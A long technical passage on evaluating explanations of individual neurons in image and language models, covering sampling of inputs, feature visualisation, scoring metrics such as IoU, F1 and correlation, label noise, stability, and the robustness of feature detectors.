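MILAN, an earlier method for describing image neurons, uses only the 15 strongest images, which account for about 0.25% of the effect. On average, each of the top 100 images has more than seven times the effect of an average image, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total. Part of the effect on the other images may also be an artefact of the ablation. If later layers rely on a moderate background level from a channel, setting that channel to zero disturbs them regardless of what the image shows.

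More important for labelling, a neuron's weaker activations can have different causes from its strongest ones. Oikarinen and Weng divided each neuron's activation range into eight equal bands and plotted which classes of image fell in each. Neuron 136 responded to snow and skiing in its top bands and to dog-like animals lower down. A person who saw only the photographs that activated it most would label it "snow" and miss the dogs. Neuron 140 responded to birds across almost its whole range, but to different kinds at different levels. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports something similar in language models, where different concepts produced separate, bell-shaped distributions of activation in the same neuron.

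Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts, which they call a linear explanation:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ appears in image $x$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $s(x)$ is the predicted activation. The explanation for neuron 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To find the concepts, Oikarinen and Weng used either the dataset's own labels or estimates from SigLIP, a model that judges how well a phrase matches a picture. They fitted weights to the whole range of activations, then built a short list by repeatedly adding the concept that most improved the prediction, stopping at ten concepts or when another would improve it too little.

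They tested the explanations on 10,000 ImageNet photographs that they had not used for fitting, with a different SigLIP model judging which concepts were present. For neurons near the end of ResNet-50, the predicted and real activations had an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.29 for the version that relied on dataset labels and 0.19 for the best earlier method. In a harder test, they replaced the real activation in the network with the predicted one and measured how much the network's loss changed. Always predicting the neuron's average activation scores 0 on this test, and a perfect prediction scores 1. Linear explanations scored 0.073 and the best earlier method scored 0.022.

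The comparison supports Oikarinen and Weng's point that a description of a neuron's strongest activations describes the others poorly, although a weighted sum of up to ten concepts has an obvious advantage over a single phrase, and the earlier methods were designed to describe only strong activations. Most of the variation in activation remains unexplained, since a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to only about 14% of it.

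Some of this difficulty is expected. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used an image-similarity program in place of human judges. The program was given the images that activated a neuron most strongly and had to pick which of two new images also activated it strongly. Its accuracy fell as the new images' activations became less extreme. Differences among weak activations may be subtle or may not correspond to anything a person would name. Dividing activations into bands of equal width can also mislead, because the top bands contain far fewer images than the others, and a chart of the bands makes a rare response look as common as a frequent one.

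### Images computed to excite the neuron

Erhan's search for the input that most activates a neuron, which researchers now call feature visualisation, avoids the limits of a dataset. The procedure starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x a(x)$$

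Here $\nabla_x a(x)$ stands for those calculated effects and $\eta$ for the step size. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) repeated this step 2,560 times for each of its pictures. The method suits images better than text because there is nothing halfway between two words.

An image optimised only to activate the neuron strongly is mostly fine-grained noise that resembles nothing in a photograph. Researchers therefore penalise fine detail, or shift, scale and rotate the image slightly at each step so that only robust patterns remain. They can also require the image to be plausible according to a second model trained on real images. This gives the most realistic results, but it is then hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the second model.

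The main advantage of a computed image is that it can separate what excites the neuron from what merely accompanies it in photographs. Olah and colleagues show neurons for which the photographs that excite them most suggest baseballs, animal faces or clouds, while the computed images suggest stripes, snouts or fluffiness. However, a single computed image may show only one of the things a neuron responds to. For one neuron, it looked like the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues computed several images using an objective that also favoured differences between them, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. Favouring differences can also add irrelevant details to the images.

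*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants used these images to predict which pictures would strongly activate a channel. They were right 82% of the time, against 50% by chance. With ordinary photographs that activated the channel, they were significantly more accurate, and also faster and more confident.

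*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) tested whether the network processes a computed image in the same way as the photographs that the image is supposed to explain. The test used the last layer of Inception-V1, where each unit corresponds to a known class, such as "cat". If a computed cat image is a good guide to how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units as real cat photographs do. The paper measured the similarity in each layer on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The computed images scored near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

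Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for almost any broad family of functions, including neural networks, two functions can share the same highest and lowest points and differ widely everywhere else. Knowing which input most activates a neuron therefore doesn't guarantee that someone can predict its activation on a new input, or even whether that activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. The proof concerns the worst case, and the participants who scored 82% show that typical neurons are more predictable than that. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore what a neuron might respond to but not to confirm it, and always together with other methods such as dataset examples.

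Choosing which computed image to show is also difficult. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity. Several runs for a brain area that responds to faces produced face-like pictures, but the clearest face did not have the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing representative pictures by inspection. That is reasonable for an illustration, but if the person choosing already expects a face, the choice is no longer evidence that the unit prefers faces.

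### Inputs written to test a guess

Once a researcher has a guess, they can write inputs to test it, such as "2001 sheep" for a neuron that supposedly detects years. They can also replace only one word in a sentence or, for a curve-detecting neuron, draw curves at controlled angles. Such inputs test only the alternatives that someone thought of, and if they all follow one template, the neuron may be responding to the template.

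Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, argues that handwritten templates are too rigid and samples of real text too loose. His alternative is to generate inputs by program from a stated list of ingredients. To find neurons for Python's `for` loop in the code model OpenCoder-1.5B, he generated one set of prompts with real loops and another with the word "for" in comments, strings and names, or in its other grammatical role. The program drew the surrounding code at the rates found in about 253,000 public Python files. A third set of ordinary code gave each neuron's usual average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The neuron's response to the loop is then

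$$r = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{loops}}\left(\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{other uses}}\left(\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

so a value of 2 means that the neuron responds to the loop by two of its usual spreads more than to the word alone. Wilam measured $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately for different kinds of position in the code, because a neuron's usual activation differs between, say, a keyword and a variable name.

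In Python, the word "for" appears both in loops and in comprehensions, which are short expressions that build lists. Wilam compared the 5% of neurons that responded most to loops with the 5% that responded most to comprehensions, and only about a quarter were the same. The overlap between two sets of loop prompts was 87%, and chance would give 5%. Someone who tested a neuron only on loops and labelled it "the keyword `for`" would therefore probably be wrong about comprehensions.

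Wilam generated all the prompts twice to see how much the results depended on the particular prompts drawn. The two versions agreed closely across 188 Python constructs, and for those he checked, a median of 56 prompts out of 720 came close to the full result. Changing the proportions of the surrounding ingredients typically had more than twice the effect of drawing new prompts, and more inputs from an unrepresentative source would not have corrected this. He also could not fully control the ingredients. With `for` loops and seven other compound statements, the code around the construct differed between the two sets of prompts despite an attempt to match it, so part of the measured response may be due to that code.

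### A sampling procedure

These methods make different mistakes, so a researcher can use each to check the others:

1. Choose at least three datasets that differ in subject and style, including one close to the network's training data and one close to where people will use the explanation. Set one aside completely. A random split of a single dataset protects against overfitting to particular inputs, but both halves share the dataset's peculiarities.

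2. Divide the remaining inputs before looking at any activations. Oikarinen and Weng used 70% for fitting, 10% for adjusting settings and 20% for testing. Near-duplicates, such as passages from one document, should stay in the same part.

3. Rank the inputs within each dataset separately. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top-ten activations from two collections, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more than every top sentence from the other, so a pooled top ten would have hidden the weaker collection.

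4. From each dataset, take the strongest inputs, a similar number from each of several activation bands, and some on which the neuron doesn't fire. Record how many inputs each band really contains, so that later calculations can restore the true proportions. Using only the strongest inputs and a random draw misses much of the middle and also distorts some scores.

5. Mix in sets of random inputs, and have at least two people look for patterns without knowing which sets are which. If they find patterns in the random sets nearly as often, the patterns in the neuron's sets count for little.

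6. Write the explanation from the first part of the data, using computed images as a further source of guesses where the network takes images. Then write new inputs that separate it from its closest rivals, and revise it if necessary.

7. Fix the wording and the firing threshold, then test on the unused inputs and the reserved dataset, with a fresh set of written cases. Report the results for each dataset and activation band separately, and repeat the test on a second random draw. If the explanation changes after this, the next test needs new inputs.

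A researcher who used the Quora data to label neuron 221 "questions about the meaning of songs" would discover the problem at the last step, when the neuron activated on passages about people emptying their pockets in the reserved novels. The label might still be useful for sorting Quora questions if it passed tests on unused questions at every level of activation and the researcher stated in the explanation that it applied only to Quora questions.

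## Measuring how well an explanation matches the neuron's firing

The last step of that procedure produces two lists of numbers, one giving the neuron's activation on each unused input and the other marking which of those inputs the explanation covers. A metric reduces the two lists to a single score. The choice of metric matters because the same explanation of the same neuron can score 0.999 on one metric and 0.5 on another.

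### Precision, recall, IoU, F1 and correlation

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies into this common form so that they could compare them. Write $a_i$ for the neuron's activation on input $i$ and $c_i$ for that input's concept label, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The label can also be a fraction, for example when two of three annotators see the concept. Most metrics need a plain yes or no for both, so the researchers count a neuron as firing when its activation is in some top fraction, such as the top 5%, and round the labels. Every input then belongs to one of four groups:

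| | Neuron fires | Neuron does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation covers the input | $H$ (hits) | $E$ (extras) |
| Explanation does not cover it | $M$ (misses) | $Z$ (neither) |

With the letters standing for the number of inputs in each group, four of the common metrics are:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{H}{H+E}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{H}{H+M}$$

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{H}{H+E+M}\qquad F_1=\frac{2H}{2H+E+M}$$

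Precision is low when the explanation covers many inputs on which the neuron doesn't fire. Recall is low when the neuron fires on many inputs that the explanation leaves out. Either problem lowers IoU and F1. IoU and F1 always rank explanations in the same order, because $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, but F1 is higher for partial matches, so an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67.

Pearson correlation uses the activations themselves and needs no firing threshold:

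$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $N$ is the number of inputs, $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ are the averages of the two lists, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ are their standard deviations. The correlation is 1 if the activation rises in exact proportion to the label, and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

Papers differ in which way round they define precision and recall, so readers should check. The definitions above treat the firing as the truth and the explanation as a prediction of it. Someone who wants to use the neuron as a detector would treat the concept as the truth and the firing as the prediction, which swaps $E$ with $M$ and so swaps precision with recall. Oikarinen and colleagues note that their "recall" is what Zhou and coauthors called "precision" in 2015. Later in the year they published that comment, Oikarinen and the same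 two colleagues swapped their own names for the two measures in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Precision and recall can differ widely. Under the definitions used here, the "snowy mountain" label discussed earlier has a precision of 0.95, but its recall is only 0.018 if one picture in a hundred shows a snowy mountain.

### A neuron that fires on pets

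Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the metrics with six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron fires on the first three, so the correct explanation is "pet". They give the recall, precision and IoU of four explanations, and F1 and correlation follow from the same six images:

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
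|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | undefined |

"Animal" has perfect recall because it covers all six images, including every one the neuron fires on. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision because the neuron fires on every dog and every cat. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1. The correlation for "animal" is undefined because the label never varies across the six images. Adding a picture of a car would make it 0.35.

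These scores depend on which inputs the tester includes. On the first three images alone, "animal" and "pet" would both have an IoU of 1. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) gives the example of a search for units that represent politicians. A dataset of only people's names can't separate "politician" from the broader "political", which also covers phrases like "The Democratic Party". A dataset of politicians' names and random tokens can't separate "politician" from "person", because few random tokens refer to people.

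### Neurons that rarely fire

The pet neuron fires on half of its inputs, but many real neurons fire far less often, and the training of SAE features encourages them to be rare. Suppose a neuron fires on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and the explanation covers those 10 and 10 others. Half of what the explanation covers is wrong, and its IoU is 0.5. But its accuracy, the share of inputs on which the explanation and the neuron agree, is

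$$\frac{H+Z}{N}=\frac{10+9980}{10000}=0.999$$

Almost all of the accuracy score comes from inputs on which the neuron does not fire, so an explanation that covered no inputs would be wrong only about the 10 firings and would also have an accuracy of 0.999.

A popular metric called AUC has a similar weakness. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen firing input has a higher concept label than a randomly chosen non-firing one, with ties counting as half. In this example, only 10 of the 9,990 non-firing inputs tie with the firing ones, so the AUC is 0.9995.

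### The Missing Labels and Extra Labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this kind of example into two tests that any reasonable metric should pass. A correct explanation should score higher than one that is too narrow, and also higher than one that is too broad. They proceeded as follows:

1. Take a neuron and the concept that best describes it, and calculate the metric's score.
2. For the Missing Labels Test, change each 1 in the list of concept labels to 0 with a probability of one half. This imitates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that fires on all cats.
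3. For the Extra Labels Test, go back to the original labels and change randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s. This imitates an explanation that is too broad, such as "animal" for a neuron that fires only on dogs.
4. Calculate the score again with each altered list. Count a success if the score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, has dropped by more than 0.001.
5. Repeat this for many neurons. The metric passes if its score drops in more than 90% of cases in both tests.

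They ran the tests on real neurons in eight settings, covering both image and language models. They also simulated ideal neurons that matched a concept perfectly and fired on anything from half of the inputs to one in 10,000, and a metric had to pass on these as well. The results on real neurons for 12 of the 18 metrics were:

| Metric | Score dropped with labels missing | Score dropped with extra labels | Passed |
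|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
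| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | No |

Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the averages. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the tester varies the minimum concept label that counts as covered. Spearman correlation compares the rank orders of the two lists, which depend mostly on the many inputs where the neuron is quiet and the concept is absent. Only the first five metrics passed, while two others gave inconclusive results and the remaining 11 failed.

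Recall fails the Extra Labels Test because it depends only on the inputs that make the neuron fire. Adding labels to other inputs can't lower it, and adding a label to an input that makes the neuron fire raises it. This is a serious problem for the most common kind of human study, in which people look at the inputs that most activate a neuron and judge whether the explanation describes them. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, such a study measures only recall, so "animal" would score as well as "pet".

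AUC can detect an overly broad explanation if the neuron fires often. The 10,000-input example amounts to one run of the Extra Labels Test on a neuron that fires rarely, and there the AUC drops by only 0.0005 while the IoU drops by half. Researchers still use AUC; for example, van der Ben and colleagues reported it in 2026 for a score based on whether a language model can tell activating passages from others.

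With top-and-random sampling, a tester avoids labelling a whole dataset by scoring the explanation on a small set, half of it from the neuron's strongest inputs and half drawn at random. In these tests, each half contained 25 inputs. Twenty-five random draws from the 10,000 inputs would include one of the 10 that the explanation wrongly covers only about once in 40 attempts, and otherwise the tester would see no sign that the explanation was too broad. The simulation gave almost the same figure. For an ideal neuron that fired on one input in a thousand, extra labels lowered the top-and-random correlation in 2.7% of runs. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Huang and his colleagues found that explanations with very high top-and-random scores could have low F1 scores.

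Precision, by contrast, fails to detect missing labels. If someone removes half of an explanation's labels at random, the neuron still fires on about the same share of the inputs still labeled, so precision rises about as often as it drops. The difference in mean activation between inputs with and without the concept fails for the same reason.

These tests add and remove items at random, but a person who writes a bad label usually chooses a related concept. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random changes with real broader and narrower classes from WordNet, a database of word meanings, the five passing metrics still passed. Some of the failing metrics did better. For example, AUC dropped for 52% of neurons with real broader classes, compared with 17% with random ones.

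A metric that passes on average can also do poorly in some cases. In the last layer of a network that classifies scenes, removing half of the labels lowered IoU and F1 for only 57% of neurons, but lowered correlation for 99%. IoU did much better on hidden neurons, but their correct concepts were unknown, so the researchers used whichever concept had the highest IoU, which gave that metric an advantage.

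The researchers argue that most labels that are wrong in practice are too broad or too narrow. A label that names only one of the things a polysemantic neuron responds to is too narrow, and "bird" is too broad for a neuron that fires only on flying birds. Some labels are both. "Animal" is too broad for a neuron that fires on dogs and cars because it includes cats, and too narrow because it leaves out cars.

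### Neurons whose function is known

In the last layer of a classifier, each neuron corresponds to a class, so researchers know the correct explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues used such neurons, along with units trained to recognise named features of birds, in ten settings. They scored every neuron against every concept on a list and measured how consistently the correct neuron-concept pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A result of 1 means they always did, and guessing gives a result near 0.

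Correlation did best, with an average of 0.88. Cosine similarity averaged 0.87, AUPRC averaged 0.84, and IoU and F1 both averaged 0.81. Top-and-random correlation averaged 0.66 and Spearman correlation only 0.09. Precision, which had failed the Missing Labels Test, averaged 0.80, almost the same as IoU.

The list of concepts greatly affected some metrics' scores. When it contained only the 1,000 ImageNet classes, almost any metric could identify the right one, and top-and-random correlation scored 0.9993. But a metric that can distinguish cats from lorries may still fail to distinguish cats from animals in general. After the researchers added 400 broader classes and neurons to match, top-and-random correlation fell to 0.44 and recall fell from 0.999 to 0.08, while ordinary correlation still scored 0.94.

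A separate flaw of cosine similarity is that it changes when a constant is added to every activation. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of the bird-feature units, its score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.05, and no other metric changed. The next layer can cancel such a shift, so the shift has no functional importance and correlation is the safer choice. Recent work on language models also uses correlation. For example, *NeuronScope* (2026) calculates the correlation between real activations on held-out text and those predicted from the explanation.

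The ranking comes mostly from last-layer neurons, and Oikarinen and his coauthors warn that hidden neurons may differ. The two tests have a firmer basis because the failures result from how the formulas behave in any network when a neuron rarely fires.

### Where the concept labels come from

All of these scores require knowing which inputs contain the concept. The labels may come from an annotated dataset, from paid annotators, or from a model such as SigLIP, whose outputs Oikarinen and Weng adjusted to agree with existing human labels. Some researchers instead ask a generative model for pictures of the concept and compare them with ordinary pictures from a dataset. They usually treat all the ordinary pictures as lacking the concept, although some contain it, which is the same error that the Missing Labels Test introduces on purpose. Such studies therefore tend to use metrics that missing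 labels don't affect, but these metrics can't detect an explanation that is too narrow. Huang and his colleagues addressed this by measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, then combining the two into an F1 score.

Human labels contain errors too, and for rare concepts these errors can make a correct explanation score badly. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (also titled *Beyond Top Activations*), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". Suppose a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images, a neuron fires on exactly those 10, and one worker labels each image. The workers would correctly mark about 9 of the 10 images, but also about 1,300 others by mistake. The correlation between their labels and the neuron's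 firing would be about 0.07, even though the explanation is perfect.

The researchers reduced this problem by calculating how likely the concept is to be present, given the ratings. With $k$ positive ratings out of $m$, an error rate $\eta$ and a prior probability $\beta$ that the concept is there, the estimate is

$$P=\frac{(1-\eta)^{k}\,\eta^{\,m-k}\,\beta}{(1-\eta)^{k}\,\eta^{\,m-k}\,\beta+\eta^{k}(1-\eta)^{m-k}(1-\beta)}$$

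They set $\eta$ to 0.13 and, in one version, the prior $\beta$ to 0.01. One positive rating then gives a probability of only 6%, and positive ratings from two workers give 31%. Another version took the prior for each image from SigLIP's estimate, which reduced the number of ratings needed about fivefold.

Labelling every image in the ImageNet validation set would have cost about $600 for each explanation of each neuron. The researchers therefore sampled images unevenly, favouring those that activated the neuron and that SigLIP thought contained the concept. They corrected for this by dividing each image's contribution by how much they had oversampled it. If $q_i$ is the probability of drawing image $i$ and $S$ is the sample, the estimated correlation is

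$$\rho_S=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{1/N}{q_i}\cdot\frac{(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

The method estimated the average and spread of the labels with the same correction, and needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling for the same error. Top-and-random sampling also favours strong inputs, but people normally use it without the correction. Adding the correction would remove the bias, though with 25 random inputs the result would still be very noisy.

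Together these methods made it possible to evaluate 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs for $720, with an expected error of 12 to 16% of the correlation. However, the human scores were not fully independent of SigLIP. The best-performing method, a one-concept version of Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations, had used SigLIP to find its concepts. It still came first when the researchers used the fixed prior, which makes the result more convincing, but SigLIP had helped choose the images for that evaluation too.

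### Sampling error and unstable labels

Even with perfect labels, a score from a limited number of inputs is only an estimate. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far it can be from the true value. They assume that the tester draws inputs independently from one distribution and has a finite list of candidate concepts. For a single explanation, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most

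$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of inputs that the metric uses: all $N$ for accuracy, $H+E+M$ for IoU, $H+E$ for precision and $H+M$ for recall, as those terms are used here. A longer list of concepts is more likely to contain one that scores well by chance, so for a list of $|C|$ concepts they replace $\delta$ with $\delta/|C|$. The true score of the winning concept is then at most $2r$ below that of the best concept on the list.

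With 50,000 images, a list of 1,198 concepts and 95% confidence, $r$ is about 0.01 for accuracy. If the neuron fires on 1% of the images and a candidate covers few others, IoU depends on little more than 500 images, and $r$ is about 0.10. The winner's IoU could then be 0.2 below the best available. Typical IoU values are themselves that low, so the bound is of little use. Halving it requires four times as many inputs.

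In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy converged fastest, though it is one of the least informative metrics. For a concept present in one input in a thousand, AUC and precision converged much more slowly than IoU and recall. They have no formula for the error in correlation, but in the simulations it also shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of inputs.

A proposed bootstrap procedure tests whether a neuron's label would change with a slightly different sample. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and runs the labelling method again. After 100 such runs, the researcher collects labels, starting with the most frequent, until together they account for at least 95 runs. These labels form a set of one or more candidate concepts. Because the neuron's activations need to be calculated only once, 100 runs added only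 about 30% to the running time in one experiment.

Yan and colleagues applied it to Network Dissection, Bau and his colleagues' method of matching neurons to marked areas, and to CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to find matching words. The table gives the average share of runs that agreed on the commonest label, and the average number of labels needed to account for 90% of runs:

| Image network | Network Dissection: agreement | Labels needed | CLIP-Dissect: agreement | Labels needed |
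|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

So a published label for a ConvNeXt neuron would often be one of about six or seven the same method could have produced.

The paper proves a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other concept's by some fixed margin. Both assumptions are hard to check for a hidden neuron, and near-synonyms on the list would violate the second. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent trials, although they all reuse one dataset. In addition, the formula in the theorem differs from the last line of its proof. "95 of 100 runs" is safer to read as a measure of stability than as a 95% chance that the set is right.

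Neither the error bounds nor the bootstrap accounts for a change of dataset, which produced the illusion in BERT. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports a similar problem in an image network. Network Dissection gave 69 of 123 neurons very different labels when the researchers switched between two collections of annotated photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Polysemantic neurons could explain only a few of these cases, since just 7 of the 69 neurons matched both labels with an IoU above 0.04.

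### How high a score has to be

Researchers have no agreed threshold. An IoU of 0.04 counted as a match in that comparison, although it means the neuron's active area and the labelled object share only 4% of the area they cover together. The study that confirmed the "snowy mountain" label required a precision of 0.8 and set no minimum for recall. These numbers aren't comparable, and even a single metric has different limits for different neurons. If a tester counts the top 0.5% of activations as firing and the concept appears in 5% of inputs, IoU can't exceed 0.1, however good the explanation is.

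Correlation also can't reach 1 when the explanation gives only a yes or no but the neuron's firing varies in strength. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 10 inputs that contain a concept, with an activation of 1 on five of them and 3 on the other five. The explanation identifies every firing correctly, so its IoU is 1, but its correlation is 0.89 because it doesn't predict how strongly the neuron fires.

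The square of the correlation gives the share of the variation in activation that the explanation accounts for. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and 0.5 leaves three quarters. In the crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 100 neurons from each of two image networks. The best method's one-concept explanations had an average correlation of 0.19, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Rating errors probably lowered this, since a fully automated evaluation with SigLIP gave the same method averages of 0.24 and 0.30, though these still leave more than 90% of the variation unexplained. Longer explanations help somewhat. Allowing linear explanations based on dataset labels to use several concepts (4.4 on average) raised their correlation on ResNet-50 from 0.18 to 0.29.

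A middling score also doesn't show what kind of mistake the explanation makes. For the neuron that fires on 10 of 10,000 inputs, an explanation that covers only 5 of the firings has an IoU of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.71. An explanation that covers all 10 firings and 10 other inputs has the same scores. If the label is "deception" and a safety team uses the neuron as an alarm, half of the alarms are false in the first case, while in the second every alarm is genuine but the neuron fires on only half of the deceptions. The team can tell these cases apart only if the tester also reports precision and recall.

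## How robust a feature detector's response must be

Precision and recall describe a neuron's response only on the tested inputs. The "deception" neuron may have high precision and recall on English chat logs but stay at zero when a lie from those logs is translated into French, or fire on sarcasm if the logs contained none. People who write that a neuron "detects" deception usually mean that it would stay accurate under changes like these, but they seldom list the changes.

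### Four demands on a detector

A detector should keep firing when irrelevant properties change. To test this, a researcher takes inputs that contain the feature, changes one irrelevant property at a time, such as colour, size or wording, and records how often the neuron still fires. If a dog neuron fires on 90% of colour photographs of dogs but only 30% of the same photographs in grey, its response depends on colour. In text, a common word like "on" can reach the model as four different tokens, depending on whether it has a capital letter and whether a space precedes it. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes many neurons that fire on one particular word, and neurons that seemed to be near-duplicates sometimes responded differently to these variants. A label such as "the word 'on'" therefore needs testing on all four.

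A detector for X should also stay silent on near misses, which are inputs that resemble X as closely as possible without being X. For a dog neuron these could be wolves and foxes, and for the "on" neuron they include the same letters at the start or in the middle of a longer word. Testers need to collect near misses deliberately and report the results on them separately, because an ordinary dataset contains so few. If one in a thousand dog-free pictures shows a wolf, a neuron that fires on every wolf could still be silent on 99.9% of dog-free pictures.

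A neuron's activation should vary systematically with the property its label names. A tester can build a series of inputs that differ only in that property, write down the expected pattern of activations, and then measure them. The neuron that supposedly detects the years 2000 to 2003 should activate strongly for those years and less for earlier or later ones.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on a Donald Trump neuron in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They compared the neuron's activations on photographs of various people giving speeches. It responded most strongly to Trump, more weakly to Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with him, and negatively to Martin Luther King. This order follows political association, which suggests that "Trump and things associated with him" is a better label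 than "Trump's face".

Another CLIP neuron, for East Africa, responded to different properties at different activation levels. At its strongest activations, it responded to flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activations, which are much more common, it seemed to respond mostly to people's ethnicity. Goh and colleagues suggest this is because flags are strong evidence of a region but rare, while every picture of a person provides weak evidence through ethnicity. Someone who used the neuron to find pictures of East Africa would mostly be sorting people by appearance.

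Finally, the response should hold on kinds of data that the probing dataset lacked. The tester lists the kinds of input that the label implies and scores each missing kind separately. Goh and colleagues describe a neuron in Inception-V1, an older image network, that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them. A dataset of only photographs could not have revealed this. A "positivity" neuron in CLIP responded across several languages, to pictures of the words "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". But the researchers found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning, so "thanks in any language" would be too broad a label.

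The invariance test and the near-miss test can give opposite results on the same input. Firing on a cartoon dog is correct if the neuron's label is "dogs, however depicted", but an error if the label is "real dogs". The tester therefore has to decide which properties are irrelevant before measuring anything. Researchers have no general pass mark for these tests. One of the few numerical standards they could borrow is the physiologists' rule that a face cell must respond twice as strongly to faces as to similar objects.

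### Tuning curves and the best stimulus

A tuning curve plots a neuron's activation against one property of the input, such as the angle of an edge. Its peak shows which value excites the neuron most, and its width shows how selective the neuron is. If the curve is flat, the neuron is invariant to that property. The input that most excites a neuron shows only where the peak is.

Paiton's *Understanding neurons using response geometry* explains how much this leaves out. A grey image of 10 by 10 pixels is a point in a 100-dimensional space, and the neuron's response surface is its output at every point in that space. Nobody can measure the whole surface, so Paiton takes flat slices through it. One axis of each slice is the image that most excites the neuron, and the other is a pattern at right angles to it. Paiton then joins points of equal output, like contour lines on a map.

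For a neuron that only multiplies its inputs by weights and applies a nonlinearity, these lines are always straight. If $v$ is any pattern at right angles to the weights $w$, then $w \cdot v = 0$ and

$$f\big(w\cdot(x+v)\big)=f(w\cdot x)$$

Noise at right angles to the weights therefore doesn't change the neuron's output, even when there is enough of it to hide the preferred image completely.

Two hypothetical neurons show why this matters for labels. Let $p$ be the amount of vertical edge in an image and $q$ the amount of such a noise pattern. Neuron A outputs $p$, and neuron B outputs $p/(1+q)$. Among images of fixed magnitude, where $p^2+q^2=1$, both neurons respond most to a clean vertical edge, with an output of 1. A researcher who looked only at that image would label both "vertical edge". But when $p=1$ and $q=4$, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.2, so a high output from B is much better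 evidence of a clear edge than a high output from A.

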